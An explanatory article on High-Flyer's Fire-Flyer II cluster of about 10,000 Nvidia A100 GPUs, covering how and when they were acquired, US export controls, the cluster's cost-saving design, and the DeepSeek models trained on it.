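# High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer II cluster and its Nvidia A100 GPUs

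## How High-Flyer acquired about 10,000 A100s before the US export controls

Fire-Flyer II (萤火二号) is a computing cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs owned by High-Flyer (幻方), a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, that trades shares by algorithm. GPUs are processors that do many calculations in parallel, and AI developers use them to train and run models. The A100 was Nvidia's leading GPU for data centres when it came out in 2020. High-Flyer started building the cluster in 2021 and puts its cost at one billion yuan, then about $155 million. At least part of the cluster was already running when the United States began requiring a licence to export A100s to China in August 2022.

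Fire-Flyer II is known outside Chinese finance mainly because High-Flyer went on to found DeepSeek. In April 2023 the fund announced a research group for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. That July it turned the group into a separate company, DeepSeek, led by High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek trained early models on Fire-Flyer II. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares lost about a sixth of their value in a day, and people debating whether export controls work began to cite the 10,000 A100s regularly. The dates and quantities they cite are less certain than usually presented.

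### Why a trading firm wanted GPUs

Liang and two classmates from Zhejiang University founded High-Flyer in 2015, although the Ningbo partnership through which it now operates dates from 2016. High-Flyer traces its first work on automated trading to 2008. It is a quantitative fund, which means it uses statistical models to decide what to buy and sell. According to the company history on its website, its early models were mainly linear ones and older kinds of machine learning, which ran on ordinary processors. On 21 October 2016 it opened its first live stock position based on the output of a deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers, and used GPUs for the calculation. By the end of 2017 nearly all its strategies relied on such models. It then ran short of hardware, because a single machine could not train the more complex models and demand for training runs kept growing. The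 firm needed a cluster, in which many servers can share one job.

Trading explains High-Flyer's first few hundred GPUs better than it explains ten thousand. In May 2023, Liang acknowledged to Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese business site 36Kr, that a small number of cards would be enough for quantitative investing alone. High-Flyer had also been researching broader questions, such as what kind of model could describe a whole financial market and whether it would be useful elsewhere.

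High-Flyer had enough money under management to afford Fire-Flyer II. It managed more than 100 billion yuan in 2021, according to Yicai Global (2025), compared with just over 20 billion by February 2025. That money belonged to clients, but a 1% annual fee on 100 billion yuan would bring in 1 billion yuan, the full stated price of the cluster.

### Fire-Flyer I

High-Flyer first built a smaller cluster, Fire-Flyer I. The English version of its company history gives no years, so the years here are inferred from other events in the same entries. In 2019, when it opened a Hong Kong subsidiary, the firm registered an AI research company and developed Fire-Flyer I with 500 GPUs. In 2020, when the subsidiary gained approval to invest foreign money in mainland shares, High-Flyer put the cluster into use with 1,100 accelerator cards, for a total investment of about 200 million yuan. The history does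 not specify the card model, but the 500 GPUs of 2019 cannot have been A100s, because Nvidia did not announce the A100 until May 2020.

High-Flyer retired Fire-Flyer I after 18 months of operation. The cluster started in 2020, so it was retired in July 2021 at the earliest. High-Flyer lists the retirement in the same entry as the construction of Fire-Flyer II, so the new cluster was presumably taking over the firm's work in the second half of 2021. Liang told Waves that the company's retired cards had sold second-hand for decent prices.

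### Were there 10,000 A100s in 2021?

In a 2023 interview with Waves, Liang said High-Flyer had built up its GPUs gradually, from one card at the start to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually 10,000. His figure for 2019 is twice the 500 in the company history, so he was probably speaking in round numbers. He did not say when High-Flyer reached 10,000. The company is commonly said to have bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, and Waves assumed roughly the same when it asked how he had had the foresight to stock up on 10,000 GPUs that year. Liang did not dispute the number.

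Plans for Fire-Flyer II were public by 29 January 2021. In a headline on the Sina portal that day, Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service, asked whether the machine was a match for 760,000 computers and reported that High-Flyer's funds had grown by 20 billion yuan in two months. The engineers who built the cluster also date its construction to 2021 in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which Liang co-authored. They describe a deployment of 10,000 A100s in the PCIe version, a card that fits a standard server slot. Because the paper dates from August 2024, it establishes that the cluster had 10,000 GPUs by then, but not how many it had at the end of 2021.

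A High-Flyer blog post on hfreduce, the firm's software for adding up results across GPUs, gives a smaller count of 5,000 A100s, in 625 servers of eight each. Later writers date this count to 2022. However, the post is dated 4 March 2020, ten weeks before Nvidia announced the A100, so High-Flyer must have revised it later, and the count could describe 2021 as easily as 2022.

The two totals are consistent if the cluster grew in two stages, as High-Flyer reports it did. In the entry after the one on construction, the company says it connected several 800-port switches, got past the physical limit of "Phase I" and doubled the computing capacity. That limit was probably the number of switch ports. The engineers' paper, by An and colleagues, describes two zones, each with 800 ports and about 600 GPU servers. The cluster's 180 storage servers also take up a port in each zone, which leaves almost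 none free. A first phase of 625 servers would have filled one zone, and a second zone would have brought the total to the roughly 1,250 servers in the paper.

At least part of Fire-Flyer II was running by the spring of 2022. In a blog post of 26 April 2022, *开始使用 hfai* ("Getting started with hfai"), High-Flyer invited people to apply for accounts on the cluster. Successful applicants could log in remotely and train their own models with High-Flyer's software.

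### What the GPU-hours imply

High-Flyer's published usage figures for the year of the expansion also give a rough date for the doubling. The cluster ran 1.35 million tasks that year and used 56.74 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour), with average occupancy of at least 96%.

That year was almost certainly 2022. In the same entry, High-Flyer reports charitable gifts of 221.38 million yuan by the company and 138 million yuan by an employee. Bloomberg News reported on 11 January 2023 that the fund had donated $53 million, which is about the total of the two gifts at the exchange rate of the time.

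A year has 8,760 hours, so

56.74 million ÷ 8,760 ≈ 6,480 GPUs busy on average,

and at 96% occupancy

6,480 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 6,750 GPUs installed on average.

A cluster of 5,000 GPUs could not have produced the reported total, because it would log only 43.8 million GPU-hours running nonstop for a year. A cluster of 10,000 at 96% occupancy would have logged about 84 million over the full year. The reported total falls between the two, which is consistent with High-Flyer growing from 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs during 2022. If the second 5,000 all came online at once, the total implies that this happened in late August, or in mid-September if occupancy was nearer 100%. If they were instead added at a steady rate until 31 December, the additions would have begun around late April.

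This is an inference from High-Flyer's totals, and it assumes that the firm measured occupancy and GPU-hours over the same machines. It estimates when the GPUs were running, which is only indirect evidence of when High-Flyer bought them. The firm could have bought all 10,000 in 2021 and stored half until the second network zone was ready, or it could have placed a second order in 2022. The evidence supports the claim that High-Flyer began building in 2021, ran about 5,000 A100s in the first phase and probably reached about 10,000 during 2022, which is more modest than the usual claim.

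### What the billion yuan covered

The stated cost is ambiguous too, because High-Flyer gives one billion yuan for Fire-Flyer II without saying how many GPUs that included. That is 100,000 yuan per GPU (about $15,500 at the 2021 exchange rate) if there were 10,000, or 200,000 yuan if there were 5,000, presumably including servers, network and storage. Two details seem to favour the smaller count. Fire-Flyer I cost about 182,000 yuan per GPU on the same basis, and the company history gives the one billion yuan figure in the entry before the doubling.

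Neither clue establishes whether the billion yuan covered the whole cluster or only the first 5,000 cards. Fire-Flyer I used unnamed cards and was a ninth of the size, so its cost per card is a poor guide to what High-Flyer paid on a much larger order. The announced billion yuan may well have been the budget for all phases of the project. If it paid only for the first 5,000 cards, the complete cluster cost more than the commonly quoted figure.

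### The export rules

Until August 2022, an ordinary commercial buyer in China could order A100s without a US licence. On 26 August, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 or its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the notice in a stock-exchange filing five days later and said the government's reason was the risk of military use.

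On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department turned the notice into a general rule with two thresholds. A chip needed a licence if it met both:

- **Processing:** operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, come to 4,800 or more.
- **Links:** the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more in total.

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% above the export controls' processing threshold. Its NVLink connections, Nvidia's fast links between GPUs, carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold for link speed. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later with the H800, a similarly modified H100. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, so slower links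 no longer exempted a chip.

| Chip | When the US began to require a licence for China | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 26 August 2022 | Case-by-case review of applications from January 2026 |
| H100 | 26 August 2022, before volume sales began | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| A800 | 23 October 2023 | Below the January 2026 ceiling for case-by-case review |
| H800 | 23 October 2023 | Below the January 2026 ceiling for case-by-case review |
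| H20 (a slower Hopper chip for China) | April 2025 | Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government would grant licences |
| Blackwell (the generation after Hopper) | From its launch in 2024, under the 2023 thresholds | President Trump left it out when he agreed to sales of the H200, a stronger Hopper chip, in December 2025 |

Before January 2026 the Commerce Department had presumed that it would refuse applications for the most capable of these chips.

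Chinese owners could keep running the A100s they already had, because the August 2022 notice applied to future exports, which would include replacements and spare parts. The October 2022 rule also restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as having a capacity of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a limited volume of space. By Nvidia's specifications, 10,000 A100s reach 97 petaflops on 64-bit numbers with their standard circuits and 195 with their specialised matrix circuits. A complete Fire-Flyer II was therefore either just under the 64-bit threshold or well over it, depending on which circuits one counts.

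### Stockpile or research machine?

Journalists have often called the A100s a stockpile, which implies that Liang saw the ban coming. Earlier US restrictions had given him some reason to expect it. The US put the telecoms company Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021, while High-Flyer was building the cluster.

Liang gave a different account to Waves in 2023. He said the main motive for the purchases was curiosity about what AI could do, though people tended to assume a hidden business logic. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, he said, the direction was clear and would require a great deal of computing power, yet most people still could not understand why High-Flyer was investing in Fire-Flyer II in 2021. His account suggests some foresight about the scale of AI models, but not about trade policy. He was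 also speaking after the fact, when DeepSeek was about to start and a reputation for foresight would have been useful.

High-Flyer's use of the cards mostly supports Liang's account. The firm had already grown from 500 GPUs to 1,100 before it planned Fire-Flyer II, and it announced the larger machine 19 months before the notice to Nvidia. It also ran the cluster almost continuously, which a firm stockpiling chips ahead of a ban would have no need to do. The 1.35 million tasks it ran in 2022 averaged 42 GPU-hours each, or about five hours on one eight-GPU server, which is the pattern of many people trying many things. High-Flyer gave 15.33 million GPU-hours of what it called idle capacity to research support that year. This was 27% of the year's total, equivalent to 1,750 GPUs running all year, so the firm had plainly bought more than its traders needed, as Liang said.

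High-Flyer's motive for the second phase is harder to judge. It apologised to investors for its losses in December 2021, and in March 2022 it advised clients who could not tolerate volatility to withdraw their money. It still doubled the cluster that year. Either conviction about AI or worry about future supply would explain the expansion, but it is impossible to tell which without the order dates. If Liang was building a reserve, he did not think it large enough. In a second interview with Waves, in July 2024, he said DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

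## How Fire-Flyer II works and why it cost about half as much as Nvidia's design

High-Flyer bought the A100 as a PCIe card, the cheaper of the two forms Nvidia sold. The other form, the SXM module, sits on an Nvidia-designed board where NVLink connects the GPUs. Nvidia's DGX-A100 server holds eight of these modules, and An and colleagues compare Fire-Flyer II with it throughout their 2024 paper. They report that the cluster delivers about 80% of the DGX-A100's performance at half the cost. Outsiders cannot check these figures because they come from the cluster's builders, who give prices only as ratios.

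### The node

Each node in Fire-Flyer II has eight PCIe A100s with 40 gigabytes (GB) of memory apiece, two AMD processors and one network card, which runs at 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second. Nvidia's DGX-A100 has nine such cards. At first the GPUs in a node had no direct links to one another, so they exchanged data over PCIe at roughly 27 GB/s in each direction, compared with 300 GB/s over NVLink.

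That was enough for the models of 2021, most of which had under a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 GB for a billion parameters, plus working space, so a model of that size fits on one 40 GB card. Each GPU can then keep a full copy of the model and process its own share of the data. The GPUs have to communicate only to combine their gradients, the corrections each calculates from its share. In this step, called allreduce, the GPUs add up their gradients and each receives the total.

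This arrangement was inadequate for large language models. By the same estimate, a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 200 GB of memory, so engineers have to divide it among several GPUs. One method, tensor parallelism, splits the calculations inside each layer, and the GPUs must then exchange partial results at every layer, which is slow over PCIe. High-Flyer therefore added NVLink bridges, small connectors that join two neighbouring cards at 600 GB/s, counting both directions. It had originally left them out to save money and keep the machine stable. The bridges join GPUs only in pairs, whereas a DGX-A100 gives all eight GPUs the same fast connection.

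A second method, pipeline parallelism, places successive layers on different GPUs, often in different nodes. Each node's single network card becomes the bottleneck, because its eight GPUs may need to use it at once. The engineers assigned the eight GPUs to separate copies of the model so that they would send data at different times.

### The network

High-Flyer saved on the network mostly by having fewer cards to connect. It used switches with 40 ports in an arrangement called a fat-tree. In a two-layer fat-tree, each lower switch gives half its ports to nodes and half to the upper switches, which lets any two nodes communicate at full speed. The largest such tree has

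40 × 40 ÷ 2 = 800 ports,

and takes 40 lower switches and 20 upper ones.

With one network card per node, the cluster's roughly 1,250 nodes fit into two of these 800-port trees, or zones, which have 120 switches between them. An and colleagues count 122 in all, so the other two presumably connect the zones. The same number of DGX-A100s would have 11,250 network cards, far too many for a pair of two-layer trees, so they would need a third layer. The engineers put the total for that design at 1,320 switches.

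The drawback is that nodes can exchange much less data between zones than within one. By default, the scheduling software keeps any job that uses fewer than 128 GPUs inside one zone.

Storage traffic also shares the network with communication between the GPUs, whereas a DGX-A100 cluster would normally have a separate storage network. A burst of file reads could therefore hold up training. To prevent this, the engineers gave each kind of traffic its own queue on the network hardware and spread the storage servers evenly among the switches. They also fixed the routes in advance, because they found that routes that adapt to congestion spread it further. They turned off the network cards' standard congestion control, since no settings they found suited both storage and allreduce.

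### Price and power

| | Fire-Flyer II | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per node | 8 PCIe cards | 8 SXM modules |
| Network cards per node | 1 | 9 |
| Matrix-multiplication speed | 83% | 100% |
| Price per node | 60% | 100% |
| Power per node | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Switches for about 10,000 GPUs | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price of the whole cluster | 11,600 | 23,000 |

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, so An and colleagues compare how fast the nodes do it. Getting 83% of the speed for 60% of the price means 38% more matrix multiplication for the money. The two forms of the A100 use the same chip, but Nvidia rates the card at 250 watts and the module at 400, so the card has less power to run at full speed.

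The whole cluster cost about 50% as much as the DGX-A100 equivalent (11,600 ÷ 23,000). This is lower than the 60% for a single node because High-Flyer saved proportionally more on the network than on the nodes. If the one billion yuan that High-Flyer reports spending covered all 10,000 GPUs, an equivalent cluster of DGX-A100s would have cost about two billion yuan.

Fire-Flyer II cost about half as much as Nvidia's design for the same number of GPUs, but it would have cost about 61% as much for the same matrix multiplication performance, because High-Flyer would have needed about 12,000 PCIe cards to match 10,000 SXM modules. The cost advantage is smaller still for work that involves a lot of communication, because eight of the nine network cards in a DGX-A100 carry traffic between GPUs, at a combined 200 GB/s, while a Fire-Flyer II node has 25 GB/s for all its network traffic.

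The cost comparison is with the DGX-A100, Nvidia's own branded server, but other manufacturers sold machines built around the same eight-GPU board, possibly for less. The ratio also leaves out the pay of the several dozen developers who wrote the cluster's software. An and colleagues call this expense a fraction of what thousands of GPU servers cost, which is plausible at this size, but a firm with a few hundred GPUs would find it much harder to justify.

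The engineers measured power while training ResNet, an image-recognition model, and found that their nodes drew 40% less. After allowing for the slower cards, the saving is about 28% for the same matrix work. The total roughly agrees with their other figures:

1,250 nodes × 2,500 W ≈ 3.1 MW.

The reported power use of the whole cluster, including switches and storage servers, is just over 3 MW. That leaves little power for the switches and storage servers after the GPU servers' share, but both the total and the GPU servers' figure are rounded.

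### HFReduce

Allreduce is where the cheaper hardware would have hurt most. Nvidia's own communication library, NCCL, performed badly on these nodes, so High-Flyer wrote a replacement called HFReduce, which does the adding on the main processors instead of the GPUs:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients, in chunks, to the node's main memory.
2. The processors add the eight sets of gradients together as the chunks arrive.
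3. The nodes exchange these sums over the network until each has the total for the whole job.
4. Each node copies the total back to its eight GPUs.

For the third step, HFReduce arranges the nodes in a double binary tree. In each tree, a node receives sums from up to two nodes below it, adds its own values and passes the result up. The total then travels back down. The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. A single tree would leave the bottom nodes with little work, so HFReduce uses two trees that each carry half the data, and nodes at the bottom of one are higher up in the other.

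HFReduce sends less data over PCIe than NCCL does. NCCL can arrange the GPUs in a ring and pass data around it, which takes 2*n* − 1 transfers for each unit of data among *n* GPUs. Each GPU's share of the PCIe traffic is therefore

(2*n* − 1) ÷ *n*,

or 1.94 units with 16 GPUs and almost exactly 2 with a thousand. With HFReduce each GPU sends its data out once and receives the total once. PCIe can carry both directions at the same time, so this counts as 1 unit.

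NCCL was also held back on this hardware because it sends data straight from a GPU to the network card, and AMD's "Rome" processors limit that path to about 9 GB/s, well below the card's 25 GB/s. HFReduce avoids that path by sending data from main memory. A separate copying unit on each GPU moves the data, leaving the computing circuits free to continue training.

An and colleagues tested both libraries on 186 MiB of data (about 195 million bytes) with between 16 and 1,440 GPUs. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s and NCCL 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. At the slowest of these speeds, one allreduce takes 31 milliseconds with HFReduce and 122 with NCCL. In a test on VGG16, another image-recognition model, training with HFReduce took half as long as training with the standard tool in the AI framework PyTorch, running on NCCL. Neither test measured how Fire-Flyer II would compare with a DGX-A100, where NCCL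 can use NVLink and eight more network cards.

Memory speed sets the upper limit for HFReduce. For every unit of gradient data, a node's main memory has to handle:

| Stage | Reads and writes |
|---|---|
| Copying in from eight GPUs | 8 |
| Adding the eight sets and storing the sum | 9 |
| Exchanging sums with other nodes | 5 |
| Copying the total back to the GPUs | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** |

The last stage would take eight reads if each GPU fetched the total separately. High-Flyer's software reads it once for each group of four GPUs and serves the rest from the processor's cache. The memory handles about 320 GB/s in practice, so the ceiling is

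320 ÷ 24 ≈ 13.3 GB/s.

The engineers expected about 12 GB/s after allowing for the network, but got little more than 8 GB/s. They traced the shortfall to two of the eight GPUs, which share a single connection into the processor. Either GPU could send 27 GB/s alone, but the connection carries only about 37 GB/s for both, and less when data flows both ways. The processors cannot finish adding a chunk until all eight copies arrive, so those two GPUs delay the other six.

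In a later version of HFReduce, each pair of GPUs first adds its gradients together over its NVLink bridge, so less data goes to the node's main memory. This raised the speed above 10 GB/s.

HFReduce existed well before High-Flyer turned its AI group into DeepSeek. By December 2022 the fund had built it into a library of training tools. The company blog post *haiscale* (小杞, 2022) introduced the library as scaling better than NCCL.

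### The 3FS file system

High-Flyer also wrote its own file system, 3FS (Fire-Flyer File System), to supply training data and save models during training. It runs on 180 storage servers, each with 16 solid-state drives and two network cards. The 2,880 drives hold about 44 petabytes, or about 22 petabytes of data, since everything is stored twice. The 360 network cards could together deliver 9 terabytes per second, and An and colleagues measured reads of 8 terabytes per second.

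3FS is optimised for reading over writing. A write has to pass through every server that keeps a copy of the data, while a read can go to any of them. Many servers replying to a node at once would overload its single network card, so each server sends a request and waits for approval before sending data, and the node limits how many can send at a time. This makes individual reads slower but keeps the overall flow steady.

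DeepSeek released 3FS as open-source software on 28 February 2025. The announcement, quoted by TechSpot, gave a read speed of 6.6 TiB/s (7.3 TB/s) on 180 storage servers. DeepSeek ran that test with training traffic in the background, which Tom's Hardware put at a further 1.4 TB/s. The total of 8.7 TB/s was just within the network cards' capacity.

Henry Zhu, a student outside High-Flyer, later tested 3FS on much smaller systems in *Network Storage and Scaling Characteristics of a Distributed Filesystem* (2025). On five modern servers, reads reached 10.3 GB/s, 10% below the speed predicted from the raw speed of the drives and network, and writes reached 1.8 GB/s, 14% below. Delays were about twice as long as predicted. On 18 older servers with slower drives and a slower network, throughput fell sharply under some heavy loads, and Zhu could not explain why.

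Alibaba Cloud had to do a lot of work before 3FS suited its service. On six storage servers, engineers changed the settings and raised one client's write speed from 5.3 to 31.4 GB/s and its read speed from 29.5 to 40.2 GB/s. When a storage server failed, all reading and writing stopped for 60 seconds. Servers added later stayed underused while the older ones filled up, and some writes failed even though the system had free space. These problems may have affected High-Flyer less because it ran 3FS on a fixed set of machines with its own staff on hand.

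Most outside interest in 3FS is in using it to run language models rather than train them. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The caches soon outgrow GPU memory, and 3FS can hold the overflow. *SGLang HiCache* (Xie, 2025) quotes the cloud company Novita AI on a coding assistant that stored its caches this way. The average wait for the first word of a reply fell by 56%, and the system handled twice as much work. Much of that gain comes from having a large cache rather than from 3FS itself, since Ant Group reported an 84% shorter wait on cache hits with a different storage system, Mooncake. Kunpeng, Huawei's server-processor business, publishes instructions for running 3FS on its Arm machines.

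### Sharing the machine and coping with failures

High-Flyer's scheduling software, HAI Platform, shares the cluster by interrupting jobs. When it needs nodes for something else, it signals a running job, which saves its state, reports that it is ready to stop and later resumes from the same point. Users have to write their code to allow for this. The platform allocates whole nodes rather than single GPUs, which encourages users to run on all eight GPUs in a node at once. An and colleagues credit the platform with 99% utilisation, slightly above the 96% average occupancy given in the company history.

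The ability to stop and resume jobs also limits the work lost to breakdowns. Training jobs save a checkpoint, a full copy of their state, usually every five minutes. Each node copies the data to its main memory and then writes it to 3FS at over 10 GB/s, while training continues. A failure therefore loses at most about five minutes of work, plus the time to restart. The platform also tests every node weekly and takes faulty ones out of service.

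Nvidia's driver software logged 12,970 GPU errors on the cluster in a year:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 5,521 | 42.57% |
| Probably users' software | 7,114 | 54.85% |
| GPU memory | 277 | 2.14% |
| Other GPU faults | 58 | 0.45% |

Excluding software errors, NVLink accounts for 94% of errors, or about 15 a day. The engineers blame the bridge connectors and know of no good way to prevent the errors except to remove bridges that fail repeatedly. Their early worry about stability was justified. The GPUs seldom failed outright, but some miscalculated without triggering an error, and the engineers noticed only when a model's training went wrong.

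Network links were the other weak point, and one bad link can stop a job that spans many nodes. Links caused 89 of the 292 memory and network faults that the engineers recorded between October 2023 and March 2024.

### What DeepSeek changed in its next cluster

An and colleagues consider the design adequate for early large language models but say that it had reached the limit of what PCIe GPUs could do. The design is poorly suited to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so every GPU has to send different data to many others. HFReduce helps little because this data doesn't need to be added together on the way, and eight GPUs sharing one network card soon have to wait to send their data.

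The engineers planned one network card per GPU for their next cluster. To keep the switches affordable, they proposed several separate two-layer networks, called planes. Four planes of 128-port switches could connect 4 × 128² ÷ 2 = 32,768 GPUs without a third layer. At that stage they still planned to use PCIe cards.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster that used SXM modules instead. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), each node had eight H800s (modified H100s) and eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards. That is 50 GB/s per GPU, compared with about 3 GB/s in Fire-Flyer II. A ninth card connected the node to 3FS over a separate storage network. DeepSeek thus returned to the DGX-A100's nine network cards per node and gave up two of Fire-Flyer II's main savings, the PCIe GPUs and the shared network.

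DeepSeek's V3 network kept the two-layer switching and had eight planes, one for each GPU in a node. It cost an estimated $4,390 per connection, compared with about $7,500 for a three-layer tree. The design had room for 16,384 GPUs, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000, citing policy and regulatory constraints.

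## What the A100s were used for and what they show about export controls

Before High-Flyer turned to large language models in 2023, it used Fire-Flyer II for trading research, its own AI research and supporting other researchers. It has not published how much of the cluster's time went to trading. High-Flyer says that supporting other researchers took 27% of the GPU-hours in a year that was almost certainly 2022. Trading could have used at most the remaining 41.41 million GPU-hours, equal to about 4,700 GPUs running all year. It probably used much less, since the whole firm had managed with Fire-Flyer I's 1,100 GPUs until 2021.

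High-Flyer does not say who received the 27%. It had invited applications for accounts in April 2022, so outside researchers presumably got at least some of it, but "research support" could also include work by High-Flyer's own scientists.

### Which DeepSeek models ran on A100s

DeepSeek used A100s from its first models onwards, usually alongside H800s. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), which covers a family of programming models with up to 33 billion parameters, reports using clusters of both chips. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which covers the company's first mixture-of-experts models, reports running every experiment on "NVIDIA A100 or H800 GPUs". Both papers describe A100 nodes with eight GPUs joined in pairs by NVLink bridges, which matches Fire-Flyer II. Neither paper specifies which models were trained on which chip.

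The clearest case is DeepSeek-VL, a model that processes images as well as text. According to DeepSeek's March 2024 paper, the 7-billion-parameter version took five days to train on 64 nodes with eight A100s each.

The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek LLM, the company's first general-purpose model, and for its successor, V2. An and colleagues write that Fire-Flyer II "now supports the training tasks" of DeepSeek's models and cite six papers, including those on DeepSeek LLM and V2. Supporting a model's training could mean anything from small experiments to the full run. DeepSeek's V2 paper mentions only H800s and gives an H800 training time for the largest version of DeepSeek LLM. The V2 citation may be a mistake, because An and colleagues cite the same paper elsewhere when they mean DeepSeekMoE.

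| Model | Released | GPUs reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | November 2023 | A100s and H800s |
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | Fire-Flyer II in some role; H800s for at least some of the largest version's training |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | A100s or H800s |
| DeepSeek-VL | March 2024 | A100s (512 for the 7-billion-parameter version) |
| V2 | May 2024 | H800s; Fire-Flyer II possibly in some role |
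| V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s |
| R1 | January 2025 | 512 H800s, after preparatory work on A100s |

DeepSeek made R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first used A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. The results were promising, so it moved to the full-sized model on 512 H800s. It trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, for 198 hours and R1 for about 80. With data preparation, the total was 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That total leaves out the A100 work, for which DeepSeek gives no figure.

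Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published these details in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The January 2025 version did not include them. DeepSeek had already reported using A100 clusters in January 2024, and its engineers had described all 10,000 cards that August, so the new information was that A100s had played a part in R1. Reuters, however, reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, in a story that CTV News carried as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

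DeepSeek doesn't seem to rely on the A100s to serve its largest models to users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek running V3 and R1 on H800s, in groups of 32 for the stage that processes a user's prompt.

### How well language models trained on the cluster

An and colleagues tested Fire-Flyer II on two language models by running the same job on increasing numbers of GPUs. If eight times as many GPUs finish a training step in an eighth of the time, the parallel efficiency is 100%. The last column of the table is a separate estimate, calculated from the step times and each model's size.

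| Model | GPUs | Seconds per step | Parallel efficiency | Share of the A100's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 64 | 64.118 | (baseline) | 51% |
| LLaMA-13B | 512 | 9.717 | 91% as reported, 82% from the step times | 42% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 | 79.615 | (baseline) | 32% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 320 | 10.71 | 92.92% | 30% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 640 | 6.535 | 76.14% | 24% |

The 91% for LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta, does not follow from the published step times:

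64.118 ÷ (8 × 9.717) ≈ 82%.

The two DeepSeekMoE figures do follow from theirs, so the 91% is probably an error or comes from a different baseline.

These speeds were ample for DeepSeek's early models. The full training run for DeepSeekMoE-16B had 106,449 steps, with the same amount of text per step as in the test. At 10.71 seconds per step, the run would take about 13 days on 320 A100s, which is 3% of the cluster.

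The cluster was even better suited to small experiments. To compare designs for *DeepSeekMoE*, DeepSeek trained models with 2 billion parameters, each small enough to fit on one GPU. At a similar speed, training one would take a little over three days on an eight-GPU node. Fire-Flyer II had about 1,250 nodes, so DeepSeek could in principle have tried hundreds of designs in a week.

### Could the A100s have trained V3?

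V3 was a much larger job. It has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

With 10,000 A100s running at 35% of their 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, training would take

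3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 312 trillion × 0.35) ≈ 3 million seconds, or 35 days.

The actual run took longer, since the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main stage of training, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Even at 24% of peak, the slowest rate in the DeepSeekMoE tests, 10,000 A100s would have needed about 50 days, so Fire-Flyer II had enough raw computing power to train V3.

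Fire-Flyer II's network was the main obstacle to training V3 on the cluster. DeepSeekMoE-16B is small enough to fit all of a layer's experts on one GPU, so the tests involved no traffic between experts on different GPUs. Each V3 layer has about 11 billion parameters, which take up roughly 176 GB during training by the usual rule of 16 bytes per parameter. That is more than the 40 GB on one of Fire-Flyer II's A100s or the 80 GB on an H800. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes, so it had to send every token's data between them.

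Even on the H800 cluster, moving this data took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to do both at once, and they sent each token to at most four nodes. Fire-Flyer II had far less network capacity for the same traffic:

- **H800 cluster:** 2,048 GPUs × 50 GB/s = 102,400 GB/s
- **Fire-Flyer II:** 1,250 nodes × 25 GB/s = 31,250 GB/s

If communication filled most of the 54 days on the H800s, the same traffic would have taken Fire-Flyer II

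54 × 102,400 ÷ 31,250 ≈ 177 days,

however well the engineers overlapped it with the calculations. This is a rough estimate for the same model arranged in the same way. DeepSeek could have designed a model that sent less data between nodes, but the smaller memory of the A100s would have pushed the other way, by forcing it to split each copy of the model among more GPUs. Some of the traffic would also have had to cross the few links between the cluster's two zones. All other work on the machine would have had to stop for about six months.

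The A100 also cannot calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of V3's matrix multiplication. Using 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. The 35-day estimate allows for the lower speed because it uses the A100's 16-bit peak, but it does not allow for the extra memory that 16-bit numbers need.

The H800s avoided most of these problems with a fifth as many GPUs. Each averaged about 343 trillion operations per second during the run, more than an A100's theoretical maximum.

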